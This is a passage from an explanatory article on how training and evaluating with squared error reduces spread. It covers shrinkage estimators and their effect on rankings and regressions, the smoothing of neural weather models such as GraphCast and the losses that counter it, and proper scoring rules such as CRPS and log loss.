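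| Estimates calculated from the data | Squared error | Distance from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| Shrunken | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Matched variance | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Matched distribution | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The simulation favours matching the whole distribution, because the estimation method was given the width of each cluster. In general, recovering the shape of a distribution from noisy measurements takes enormous amounts of data, since noise blurs its details. Estimating the variance is much easier, so an analyst with a modest number of hospitals may be better off matching only the variance.

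### Values, ranks and the histogram

Readers of hospital league tables also want to know which hospitals are best. In the school example, all the methods give the same ranking because each multiplies all the scores by the same number. The rankings can differ when some measurements are noisier than others.

Efron and Morris also analysed blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above the rate expected for its age distribution, but that figure had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced the estimate to 3.5% above expectation and moved the city from first place to twelfth. The city that replaced it at the top had a measured rate 21% above expectation, with a standard deviation of only 4 points, and its estimate hardly changed. Ranking by raw scores tends to put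 the units with the noisiest measurements at the top and bottom.

Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, consider three goals: accurate individual values, accurate ranks and an accurate histogram. No single set of estimates is best for all three. The conditional means are best for individual values under squared error, but they can do poorly on the ranks as well as the histogram. Shen and Louis therefore build a compromise in three steps:

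1. They estimate the histogram. For any threshold, the estimated share of hospitals below it is the average, over all hospitals, of the probability that the hospital's true value is below it.
2. They estimate the ranks. A hospital's expected rank from the bottom is 1 plus the sum of its probabilities of beating each of the others. If it has an 80% chance of beating each of nine others, its expected rank is 8.2. Sorting the hospitals by expected rank gives whole numbers.
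3. They combine the two by giving each hospital the value that belongs to its rank in the estimated histogram. With ten hospitals, the one ranked ninth from the bottom receives the value at the 85th percentile.

The resulting estimates have nearly the right histogram by construction, including any skew, which constrained Bayes can miss. In Shen and Louis's simulations, these estimates performed very well on all three goals. According to the thesis on disease rates, however, they depend heavily on the assumed distribution of the true values. The thesis also discusses a proposal to keep squared error but give more weight to errors at the extremes. This increases the spread of the estimates, but the size of the increase is very sensitive to the chosen weights.

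Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues argue in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* (2006) that a single set of estimates that does well on all three goals is easier to communicate and more credible than three separate answers, which would avoid the compromise. The marketing experiment supports this, since a manager who received both the shrunken estimates and the separate histogram would see negative effects in one and almost none in the other.

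### Shrunken estimates in a regression

For some purposes, shrunken estimates are better because they vary less. Economists often estimate the quality of individual teachers and then ask whether better teachers improve their pupils' later lives. Suppose each extra unit of true teacher quality raises pupils' later earnings by one unit on average, and the quality scores have the same variances as in the school example.

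The slope in a regression is the covariance of the outcome with the predictor, divided by the variance of the predictor. For the raw scores, the slope is 1/2, half the true effect, because noise in the predictor lowers it. Halving the scores halves the covariance and divides the variance by four, so the slope becomes 0.5/0.5 = 1, the true effect. Scores with the right spread give a slope of 0.707/1 = 0.707, which is too low.

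The shrunken scores work here because they are calibrated, meaning that teachers whose estimates differ by one unit differ by one unit in true quality on average. The advantage disappears when the scores are the outcome rather than the predictor, as in a study of whether training improves teachers. Raw scores then give the right slope, while shrunken scores give half that slope, which is the bias Lee and Chen described for predicted ages.

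Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, show that even with the scores as the predictor, the method needs a condition that researchers rarely mention. Among teachers of equal true quality, the amount of noise in a teacher's score must be unrelated to the outcome. This matters because noisier scores, such as those of teachers who have taught fewer pupils, are shrunk more.

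In a made-up example, half the teachers have scores with a noise variance of 1, and the other half, who teach small classes, have scores with a noise variance of 3. True quality has a variance of 1 in both groups. Quality raises later earnings one for one in the large classes but has no effect in the small ones, so the true slope for all teachers together is 0.5. The best estimates of quality keep half of each score in the large classes and a quarter in the small ones. The small classes therefore contribute less of the variation in the predictor and get too little weight in the regression, which gives a slope of 0.67 instead of 0.5.

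Chen and colleagues recommend an older correction that avoids this problem. The researcher uses the raw scores but divides the covariance by their variance minus the average noise variance. In the example, the covariance is 0.5, the variance of the raw scores is 3 and the average noise variance is 2, so the slope is 0.5/(3 − 2) = 0.5. When all scores are equally noisy, the correction gives the same slope as regression on shrunken scores. Chen and colleagues prove that more flexible forms of shrinkage cannot improve on the correction in large samples without stronger assumptions.

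Both methods still require that the noise in a teacher's score is unrelated to the outcome. This condition fails if the test scores and later earnings come from the same pupils, because an unusually able class would raise both. In simulations based on real data, regression on shrunken scores was sometimes severely biased, while the older correction performed well. When Chen and colleagues reanalysed a study of patent examiners, they found signs that the noise was related to the outcome, and the two methods' estimates differed enough to matter economically.

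## Weather models trained on squared error

Since 2023, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten the leading physics-based system at forecasts up to ten days ahead. One of these, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. It forecasts further ahead by repeating this step on its own output. Each step produces about 86 million numbers, such as temperatures, winds and humidities, on a global grid with points a quarter of a degree (about 28 km) apart.

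GraphCast's developers trained it to minimise mean squared error. Its maps for several days ahead look blurred, with weather systems in sensible places but storms too weak and small details missing. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe the first generation of such models as generally too smooth. Subich and colleagues note that the smoothing appears even in a model that works directly from observations, without a grid.

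### Two errors for one misplaced storm

Suppose a forecast has a storm of the right strength, but 500 km too far east. MSE penalises the forecast both where strong winds occur but weren't predicted and where they were predicted but don't occur. A forecast with no storm has only the first error, so its squared error is about half as large, although people on the coast would probably prefer the misplaced warning.

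Meteorologists call this the double penalty. For physics-based models, it mostly complicates score comparisons, because a more detailed model has more small features to misplace. But a neural network trained on MSE learns to avoid the penalty by weakening features whose location it can't predict.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, work out the penalty for a simple wave, such as a row of alternating high- and low-pressure areas. Let *A* be the height of its crests above the average. The forecast has the right wave but shifts it sideways by an angle *φ*, where 360° is a full wavelength. The square of each wave averages *A*²/2, and the product of the two waves averages (*A*²/2) cos *φ*. The average squared difference is therefore

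*A*²/2 + *A*²/2 − *A*² cos *φ* = *A*²(1 − cos *φ*)

A forecast with no wave has an error of *A*²/2, wherever the real wave is.

| Shift, as a share of the wavelength | Error of the shifted wave | Error with no wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5*A*² |
| 1/12 | 0.13*A*² | 0.5*A*² |
| 1/6 | 0.5*A*² | 0.5*A*² |
| 1/4 | *A*² | 0.5*A*² |
| 1/2 | 2*A*² | 0.5*A*² |

A forecast that leaves the wave out has a lower squared error than one that misplaces it by more than a sixth of a wavelength. Garg and colleagues put this threshold at roughly half a wavelength, which is too high. A forecast shifted that far has crests where the real wave has troughs, and its squared error is four times that of a forecast with no wave.

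A model can also forecast a weaker wave. Suppose the real wave is equally likely to be a sixth of a wavelength east or west of the central position. A full-height wave in the centre and no wave at all both have a mean squared error of 0.5*A*², but a half-height wave in the centre has an error of only 0.375*A*². The half-height wave is the average of the two possible waves, so it is the conditional mean. As the position becomes less certain, the wave with the lowest expected squared error gets flatter.

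The same error in kilometres matters much more for small features. For a wave 8,000 km long, a shift of 50 km is 1/160 of a wavelength and adds almost nothing to the MSE. For a wave 200 km long, it is a quarter of a wavelength, so the forecast does twice as badly as one with no wave. The formula gives the short wave about 1,300 times the error of the long one at the same height. (Garg and colleagues give 1,600, from an approximation that is accurate only for small shifts.)

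### Small details fade first

Real weather maps contain waves of every length. Subich and colleagues separate them with spherical harmonics, wave patterns on a globe that can be added together to make any map, much as pure tones can be added together to make any sound. The wavenumber is roughly the number of waves that fit around the Earth, so wavenumber 100 corresponds to a wavelength of about 400 km. The energy at a given scale is the sum of the squared wave heights at that scale, and it corresponds to the variance. The amplitude is the square root of the energy.

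The squared errors at the different scales add up exactly to the MSE of the whole map, so the earlier result about correlation and spread applies to each scale separately. In place of the correlation, Subich and colleagues use the coherence, which measures how well forecast waves of a given scale line up with the real ones. At each scale, the MSE is lowest when the ratio of forecast amplitude to true amplitude equals the coherence.

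A made-up map illustrates how training on squared error affects a forecast. The map combines a large-scale pattern, which has most of the energy and is easy to predict, with fine detail that has little energy and is hard to predict.

| | Large-scale pattern | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| True energy | 90 | 10 |
| Coherence | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| Energy in the forecast with the lowest MSE | 86.4 | 0.9 |
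| MSE of that forecast | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| MSE with the true amount of energy | 3.6 | 14.0 |

The forecast with the lowest MSE loses 91% of the energy in the fine detail. The overall variance would show only a modest shortfall, because the forecast keeps 87% of the total energy. Keeping the large-scale pattern at full strength would add almost nothing to the MSE, but keeping the fine detail at full strength would raise the error in that detail by more than half.

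Weather is chaotic, so small errors in the starting conditions grow, usually spoiling small features first and then larger ones. Garg and colleagues' theorem is that, for forecasts with the lowest MSE, the energy missing at each scale equals the variance that cannot be predicted from the starting weather. This is again the law of total variance, applied at each scale, and it holds for any kind of network. The share of energy missing is therefore greatest for small features and for forecasts many days ahead.

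Subich and colleagues observed this while training a coarser version of GraphCast. They tracked 400 km waves in the temperature about 1.5 km above the ground. Soon after the network left its random starting state, the amplitude of these waves, relative to the truth, settled close to the coherence. The network first smoothed the waves away, then gradually restored part of them as it learned to predict them. When later stages of training extended the forecasts from 6 to 72 hours, the longer forecasts became smoother.

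The smoothing also makes it harder to compare neural networks with physics-based models, which are designed to produce a realistic atmosphere at every step. A model that predicts waves of the true amplitude can have a higher MSE than a smoother one that places them equally well. GraphCast's developers repeated their comparison using optimally blurred forecasts to show that its lead did not come from smoothing alone.

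### A score that keeps the detail

Subich and colleagues changed the training objective so that a model could no longer gain by weakening its waves. For a single scale, let *a* be the amplitude of the forecast, *b* the true amplitude and *c* the coherence. The MSE is

(*a* − *b*)² + 2*ab*(1 − *c*)

The first term is an error in strength, and the second is an error in position and shape. The second term also contains *a*, so a model with imperfect coherence can reduce it by making the forecast weaker. The adjusted version replaces *ab* with the square of the larger amplitude:

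(*a* − *b*)² + 2 max(*a*², *b*²)(1 − *c*)

If the forecast is too weak, the second term now depends only on the true amplitude and the coherence, so weakening the forecast further doesn't reduce that term. If the forecast is too strong, both terms increase with its amplitude. The table gives the scores when the true amplitude is 1 and the coherence is 0.5.

| Forecast amplitude | MSE | Adjusted score |
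|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.63 |

MSE is lowest when the forecast has half the true amplitude, while the adjusted score is lowest at the full amplitude. Better coherence still lowers the adjusted score, so training still rewards putting waves in the right place. The score has no settings to tune, and like MSE it is zero only for a perfect forecast. It must treat each scale separately, because if it compared only the total energy of a map, a model could offset missing detail by exaggerating the large-scale pattern.

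Subich and colleagues started from the published quarter-degree GraphCast and trained it further with the new score, first on 6-hour forecasts and finally on forecasts of up to 72 hours. This took the equivalent of about 26 days on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year for training models of similar size from scratch. They used weather from 2016 to 2021 for training and 2022 for testing.

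The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the true energy at wavenumber 32, a wavelength of 1,250 km. Subich and colleagues take this as its effective resolution, the smallest scale at which a model behaves realistically. The retrained model had no comparable loss, but its longer forecasts had too much energy in waves shorter than about 160 km, so Subich and colleagues set its effective resolution there. The widely quoted improvement from 1,250 to 160 km therefore compares the scale where one model has too little energy with the scale where the other starts to have too much. The improvement is still large, because between those two scales the original model was missing at least a quarter of the true energy, while the retrained model was only slightly too smooth.

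To check whether the extra training alone was responsible, Subich and colleagues repeated the procedure with ordinary MSE and with mean absolute error. The model retrained on MSE remained smooth. Retraining on absolute error made it moderately sharper at wavelengths of about 250 to 1,250 km, but it was still too smooth. Since the network, data and training schedule were the same each time, this is strong evidence that the score causes the smoothing.

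### Stronger storms in the same places

Tropical cyclones are small and intense, so smoothing weakens them badly. Their tracks depend mostly on winds that vary over thousands of kilometres, which GraphCast predicts well. Subich and colleagues compared forecasts that began between 20 June and 19 September 2022 with records of real cyclones. The original model made cyclones too weak, especially in longer forecasts. The retrained model's cyclones were about as strong as those in the weather analyses it was trained on, which are themselves somewhat too weak. Both models had the same position errors. For example, both five-day forecasts of Hurricane Ian put the storm within about 125 km of its true position, but only the retrained model's forecast showed a strong hurricane.

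Retraining improved forecasts of surface winds in a similar way. At weather stations in North America, the original model's five-day forecasts had too few strong winds, while the retrained model's had about as many as the analyses. Both models produced realistic temperature extremes, probably because surface temperature depends heavily on elevation, which the models receive as an input.

In maps of a winter storm that show only features smaller than about 800 km, the two models produce very similar patterns, but the patterns are stronger after retraining. This resembles the stretched predictions described earlier, which had the right spread but no new information about individual cases. In a forecast made a week ahead, a sharp front is more realistic than a blurred one, but its position is just as uncertain, and a single map no longer shows that uncertainty as blur.

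Subich and colleagues also tested whether the added detail responded to the weather or was fixed noise. They combined nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart, and treated them as an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. The retrained model's forecasts differed more from one another, as they should, while the error of their average hardly changed. The next table gives the ensembles' continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a set of forecasts with the outcome. Lower is better, and the nominal forecast length is five days.

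| Model | Geopotential at about 5.5 km | Temperature at about 1.5 km | Humidity at about 3 km | West–east wind at about 1.5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GraphCast | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Retrained on MSE | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Retrained on absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Retrained on the adjusted score | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

More than half of the improvement in geopotential, which describes the large-scale pressure pattern, also came from retraining on ordinary MSE, as did most of the improvement in temperature. For humidity and wind, absolute error did better than the adjusted score. The ensemble results are therefore weaker evidence for the adjusted score than the energy and cyclone results.

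Realism in individual forecasts and the right amount of variation between them are also separate properties. Subich and colleagues mention an ensemble of 29 separately trained networks that had about the right spread, although each forecast was too smooth.

The adjusted score improved rainfall forecasts only slightly at long range and made them worse at short range, probably because rain is patchy and never negative, which makes it hard to represent with waves. When Subich and colleagues retrained the model only on 6-hour forecasts, it produced much more spurious detail at longer ranges, and they put its effective resolution at about 450 km.

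*FastNet* (2025) reports a similar test on a different model. The model's forecasts kept their energy over a much wider range of scales after further training with the new score than after training with MSE. However, energy at the smallest scales rose unrealistically with both scores, which suggests that the design of the network caused the rise.

### Ten models compared

Garg and colleagues ran ten models from the same 30 start dates across all four seasons and compared the forecasts with ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather. They classify seven as trained on versions of MSE: AIFS, Aurora, FengWu, FuXi, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and SFNO. The other three are AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3, which were trained on versions of CRPS, and Atlas, a diffusion model.

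After one day, nearly all the models had about the right energy down to wavelengths of roughly 270 km, so the networks could represent that detail. By day 5, the seven models had lost energy at small scales. In the pressure pattern, they had only half the true energy at about wavenumber 80 (a wavelength of 500 km). By day 15, they had only half at about wavenumber 30 (1,300 km). AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and Atlas did not show this loss.

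Garg and colleagues use the half-wavelength rule to infer from the day-5 result that storms were typically misplaced by at least 250 km. Much smaller errors would be enough to produce that result. If position were the only uncertainty and its errors were normally distributed, the forecast with the lowest MSE would lose half its energy at a wavelength of 500 km once the errors had a standard deviation of about 66 km.

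Two of the seven models, Pangu-Weather and FengWu, did not fit the pattern neatly. The paper describes Pangu-Weather's one-day forecasts as having too little energy at the smallest scales in one passage and too much in another. It suggests several causes, including the way Pangu-Weather combines 6-hour and 24-hour steps and its use of a version of MSE that weights heights differently. The weighting does not convincingly explain an excess, since GraphCast and Aurora use similar weights. FengWu's 15-day forecasts had far too much small-scale energy, apparently because errors built up as the model repeatedly used its own output. According to the theorem, a perfectly trained model never has more energy than the real atmosphere at any scale, so an excess must have some other cause.

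Garg and colleagues also warn that the ten models differ in design, training data and training method as well as in their scores. The comparison cannot separate these influences for any one model. Very different networks trained on MSE lost energy in similar ways, which supports the theory, but the retraining of GraphCast is better evidence about cause.

The three models that kept their energy had other problems. Atlas had too much energy at small scales, and the excess grew with time. Its winds, pressures and temperatures also became less consistent with one another. On a scale where 1 means that they obey four physical relationships exactly, the real atmosphere scores about 0.55, and Atlas had fallen to about 0.40 by day 15. Pangu-Weather stayed at about 0.63, more consistent than the real atmosphere. AIFS-ENS scored poorly on one of the four relationships, probably because the random noise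 it uses to create variety also produces unrealistic winds. A model can therefore have the right amount of energy at each scale and still produce an unrealistic map.

Ranking the models by RMSE would have revealed little of this. AIFS, FengWu and FuXi had the lowest RMSE at most lead times in forecasts of the pressure pattern, yet all three belong to the group that lost energy. FengWu and FuXi did well on RMSE at several lead times even though their total wind energy had drifted badly by the end of the 15 days.

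### What forecasting centres use in 2026

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two versions of its neural network, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system. AIFS Single produces one forecast at a time, and AIFS ENS produces an ensemble.

In *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) describe the version of AIFS Single that ECMWF introduced in August 2025. They trained it on MSE and acknowledge that models trained this way produce smoothed forecasts because smoothing avoids the double penalty. They cite lower training costs as a reason to keep using MSE, especially for testing new features, and note that such models can still make useful predictions of extreme events.

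In their tests over Europe in 2023, an earlier version forecast less than 1 mm of rain in a day too often and more than 10 mm too rarely. Smoothing probably contributed to the shortage of heavy rain, although the model's grid was also coarser than that of the physics-based system. Preventing the newer version from predicting negative rainfall removed much of the excess drizzle.

The first version of AIFS ENS was trained on a form of CRPS rather than squared error. ECMWF's user guide, *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, reports that the model's individual forecasts do not have the smoothing of AIFS Single and vary about as much as those of the physics-based model. As an ensemble, AIFS ENS also does better than the physics-based ensemble on most measures of accuracy and reliability in the medium range. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the current version has been in operation since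 12 May 2026 and produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each covering the next 15 days.

The ensemble can have too much spread. ECMWF lists this as a known issue for several quantities, including temperature at about 1.5 km between days 2 and 8, and notes that cloud maps still lack detail.

Other laboratories have moved to scores for whole ensembles. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) lists Huracan, Google DeepMind's FGN and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 among the recent global models trained on CRPS. Google DeepMind's GenCast and NVIDIA's Atlas use diffusion instead.

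Replacing MSE with CRPS does not guarantee the right amount of detail, because CRPS usually compares forecasts with the outcome at one grid point at a time and does little to train how neighbouring points should vary together. Lang and colleagues trained small versions of the ECMWF model with 12 objectives and found that ordinary CRPS controlled small-scale variation poorly. Scoring large and small features separately made the forecasts much more realistic. The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the method of separating them. These models had a coarse grid of about one degree and a short training schedule, so larger models might differ less.

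The second version of AIFS ENS already uses this approach, with a training score from Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*. They found that scoring two scales instead of one added very little computation to training. They present the method partly as a way to remove spurious variation, whereas training on MSE removes variation that the forecast should contain.

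ECMWF updated AIFS Single at the same time. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its forecasts look somewhat less smooth than before and that it now correctly represents the large-scale rising and sinking of tropical air. These improvements did not lead directly to better verification scores, and Clare and colleagues conclude that developers who want physically consistent forecasts also need to examine the forecasts in other ways.

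## Objectives that reward the right spread

The weather models trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) kept the fine detail that models trained on squared error lost. CRPS scores forecasts that give a probability distribution instead of a single number. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that the score is best on average when the forecast distribution is the true one, so leaving out real variation makes it worse.

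### Which forecast gets the best score

People often ask for "a forecast" without saying which feature of the distribution they want, then pick a score afterwards. Gneiting shows how misleading the resulting scores can be, using the simulation of a volatile asset described earlier. Two natural choices are to express the error as a percentage of the outcome or of the forecast. With the first, the best forecast is as close to zero as possible every day. With the second, the best forecast is 2.366 times the true conditional mean, and an "optimist" who forecasts 5 every day has a lower error than the statistician who knows how the data arose (0.87 against 0.97).

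Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a forecast should either announce the score in advance, or name the feature of the distribution they want and use a score that is lowest, on average, when that feature is reported correctly. Squared error meets this condition for the mean, and absolute error meets it for the median.

*Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) notes that no score for the variance alone always gives the correct forecast the lowest expected score. Suppose one quantity always equals 0 and another always equals 10. Both have a variance of 0, so the score would have to be lowest, in both cases, for a forecast of 0. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two applies, the expected score of any forecast is the average of its scores in the two cases. A forecast of 0 therefore still has the lowest expected score, although the variance is now 25. An analyst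 can instead request the mean and the mean of the squares, which both have suitable scores, and calculate the variance from them. Requesting the whole distribution also covers the tails.

### Proper scoring rules

Suppose the outcomes follow a distribution *Q*. A score is proper if no forecast distribution has a lower expected score than *Q*, and strictly proper if every other distribution has a higher one. (Some authors reverse the sign, so that higher is better.) Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that the true conditional distribution minimises the expected value of a proper score, just as the conditional mean minimises expected squared error. They also show that this minimiser is guaranteed to be unique only if the score is strictly proper.

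For a yes-or-no event, squared error is strictly proper. In the earlier example of rain on 30% of days, the best forecast is 0.3, which determines the whole distribution because the chance of a dry day must then be 0.7. Meteorologists call squared error for such events the Brier score. Minimising it loses no spread as long as people treat 0.3 as a probability and not as an amount of rain.

Some scores take account of spread but are not proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss a criterion for comparing models that adds the variance of the forecast to the squared error of its mean. A forecaster can always improve this score by reporting a variance of zero. The criterion equals the average squared error of random draws from the forecast, so training a model to minimise the squared error of its random draws would remove their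 randomness.

### Log loss

The most widely used proper score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance has a log loss of 1.20 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. If it rains on 30% of days, this forecaster averages 0.61. One who says 10% averages 0.76, and one who rules rain out has an infinite log loss if it ever rains.

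For continuous quantities, log loss uses the probability density, which is the height of the forecast curve at the outcome. Average log loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With logarithms to base 2, log loss is the number of bits needed to store the data using the forecast probabilities, which is why *Lossless Compression* proposes compression as a test of time-series models.

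That paper returns to its example of a series whose values are always *μ* − *a* or *μ* + *a*. A narrow normal forecast centred on *μ* has the lowest possible MSE, but it gives almost no probability to the only two values that occur. If *a* is 1 and the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.1, the log loss is about 49. Widening the standard deviation to 1 reduces the log loss to 1.4 without changing the MSE.

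Log loss gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome but not on it. It also requires a density, which many models that generate samples do not provide. If the outcomes take only certain values but the forecasts are densities, a forecaster can lower the score without limit by putting a tall, thin spike on each possible value. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting contest.

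### The continuous ranked probability score

CRPS needs only samples from the forecast, and it takes distance into account. For a forecast distribution and an outcome *y*,

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|

Here *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. The second term subtracts half the average distance between two draws, which rewards variety.

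Three women in the twelve-person survey left their height blank, and their true heights were 156, 162 and 168 cm. If a forecast gives each of these heights a probability of one third, its first term averages 5.33 cm and its second term is 2.67 cm, so its average CRPS is 2.67 cm. If a forecast gives exactly 162 cm for each woman, its first term averages 4 cm and its second term is zero, so its average CRPS is 4 cm.

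The second example applies to any single-valued forecast. All draws are the same, so the second term is zero and CRPS equals the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery count this as an advantage because it puts single-valued and probabilistic forecasts on the same scale. But it also means that a model that can produce only one value per case will learn the median when trained on CRPS, and the training will not correct its spread.

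CRPS is strictly proper because it adds up Brier scores over all possible thresholds. For each threshold, the forecast implies a probability that the outcome is at or below it, and the Brier score is the squared error of that probability as a forecast of a yes-or-no event. This error is lowest on average at the true probability, and the probabilities for all thresholds together make up the distribution.

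The formula would not reward the right spread if it used squared distances. The average squared distance from a draw to the outcome equals the squared error of the forecast's mean plus the forecast's variance. Half the average squared distance between two draws also equals the forecast's variance. Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves only the squared error of the mean, so the forecast's spread has no effect on the score.

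### A worked example

Suppose the outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a forecaster who knows the mean reports a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The difference between a draw and the outcome then has variance 1 + *s*², and the difference between two draws has variance 2*s*². The average size of a normal quantity with mean 0 is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so

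expected CRPS = √(2(1 + *s*²)/π) − *s*/√π

| Forecast standard deviation | First term | Second term | Expected CRPS | Expected log loss | MSE of the forecast mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | infinite | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 2.23 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.42 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.44 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 1.55 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.13 | 0.66 | 1.74 | 1 |

Both proper scores are lowest when the forecast has the true spread, while the MSE is the same in every row. But CRPS changes slowly near its minimum. A forecast with half the true standard deviation has a CRPS only 8% above the minimum, so a model with slightly better information and much too little spread could still get a lower CRPS than a model with the right spread.

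The two scores also rank a standard deviation of 0.5 and one of 2 differently, with CRPS placing 0.5 first and log loss placing 2 first. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Candidate forecasts are never perfect in practice, so the choice of score matters.

Unlike a comparison of histograms, CRPS also reflects how well a forecast uses the known information. In the earlier example, where the best predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the outcomes, the true conditional distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.34 and the best single prediction scores 0.48. Forecasting the distribution of all outcomes in every case scores 0.56, even though draws from that distribution reproduce the histogram of outcomes perfectly.

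### Corrections for small ensembles

Models that generate samples estimate CRPS from a few forecasts, called members. The obvious formula averages the gaps between all pairs of members, including each member's gap of zero with itself. With *M* independent members, this shrinks the second term to (*M* − 1)/*M* of its proper size. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the resulting score rewards overconfident forecasts.

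In the normal example, if the second term has a weight *w* instead of 1, the expected score is lowest when the forecast standard deviation is *w*/√(2 − *w*²). With two members, *w* is 0.5 and the best standard deviation is 0.38 instead of 1. The best standard deviation rises to 0.83 with ten members and 0.96 with fifty. A developer who trained on two members without a correction would get a severely under-dispersed model, even from a score chosen to prevent under-dispersion. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) varied this weight in Lorenz '96, a simple simulated system that researchers use as a stand-in for the atmosphere, and found that larger weights kept the members from collapsing onto one another.

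The fair version of CRPS corrects the average by leaving out the pairs of a member with itself. However, *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) points out that if every member but one equals the outcome, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. For example, with two members at 0 and 50 and an outcome of 0, both terms are 25, so they cancel and give a perfect score of 0. The paper therefore uses a training objective that is mostly the fair version, mixed with a little of the ordinary one.

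The correction also assumes that the ensemble members are independent draws from one distribution. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes a global weather model, reports the uncorrected score because the model's ensemble does not meet this condition. It notes that the corrected and uncorrected scores differ little with around 50 members.

### Right at every point, wrong as a whole

If two neighbouring towns always have the same temperature, either 10 or 20 degrees, a good ensemble has one member with 10 in both towns and one with 20 in both. Swapping the two values in the second town gives one member with 10 and 20 and another with 20 and 10. Each town still has one forecast of 10 and one of 20, so its CRPS is unchanged. But neither combination can occur, and the forecasts of the two-town average have lost their spread, since both members now give 15 when the real average is 10 or 20. *FourCastNet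 3* (2025) makes this argument for whole weather maps and adds a second CRPS term that scores the waves making up each map.

*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) compared a climate model trained with and without such an extra term. The version trained only on point-by-point CRPS had too much noise at small scales. It was also under-dispersed, as the ratio of the ensemble's spread to its error, which should be about 1, was between 0.89 and 0.93 by day 5 and between 0.75 and 0.89 by day 15. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which CRPS-trained models produce too little energy at small scales. Both are possible because point-by-point CRPS hardly constrains small-scale detail.

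The energy score extends CRPS to several quantities at once by measuring the geometric distance between whole sets of values. It is strictly proper and does detect the swap. If the temperature turns out to be 10 degrees in both towns, the good ensemble scores 3.5 and the swapped one 6.5. Subtler errors are harder to detect. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) reproduces an earlier finding that the energy score changes little when a forecast has the wrong correlation.

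The variogram score is more sensitive to such errors because it compares the forecast difference between each pair of values with the observed difference. But it cannot detect a forecast that is too warm everywhere, because adding 5 degrees to every temperature leaves the differences unchanged. In tests on financial data, *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) found that the energy score was generally worse than the alternatives at telling good models from bad ones. A version of the variogram score did best in most settings, and the paper recommends using several scores together.

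Rare extremes contribute little to an average score, so a model can have a good CRPS and poor tails. Scoring only the cases in which an extreme occurred would be worse, because a forecaster who always predicted an extreme would score best. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) instead uses a threshold-weighted CRPS, which keeps all the cases but gives more weight to the thresholds of interest.

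### Twelve thousand comparisons of accuracy and realism

Even a perfect predicted distribution gives too little variation if the user keeps only its mean. Green and colleagues observed this while measuring how much realism people lose by choosing forecasting models on MSE alone. Their theorem, described earlier, rules out a deterministic forecast that has both the lowest MSE and the right marginal distribution. They extend the theorem to whole sequences of future values. From any starting point, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the distribution of possible futures and the single forecast with the lowest MSE is the sum of the conditional variances at every step. The theorem does not determine how much realism people lose in practice, which depends on the models available.

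The study estimated that disadvantage on nine public benchmarks covering electricity, traffic, weather, air quality and exchange rates. It took seven series from each and forecast up to 200 steps ahead, which gives 9 × 7 × 200 = 12,600 comparisons. The candidates were linear models, decision trees, simple neural networks and normalizing flows, a type of network that predicts a distribution. Some forecast all 200 steps at once, and others forecast one step at a time and used each output as input for the next.

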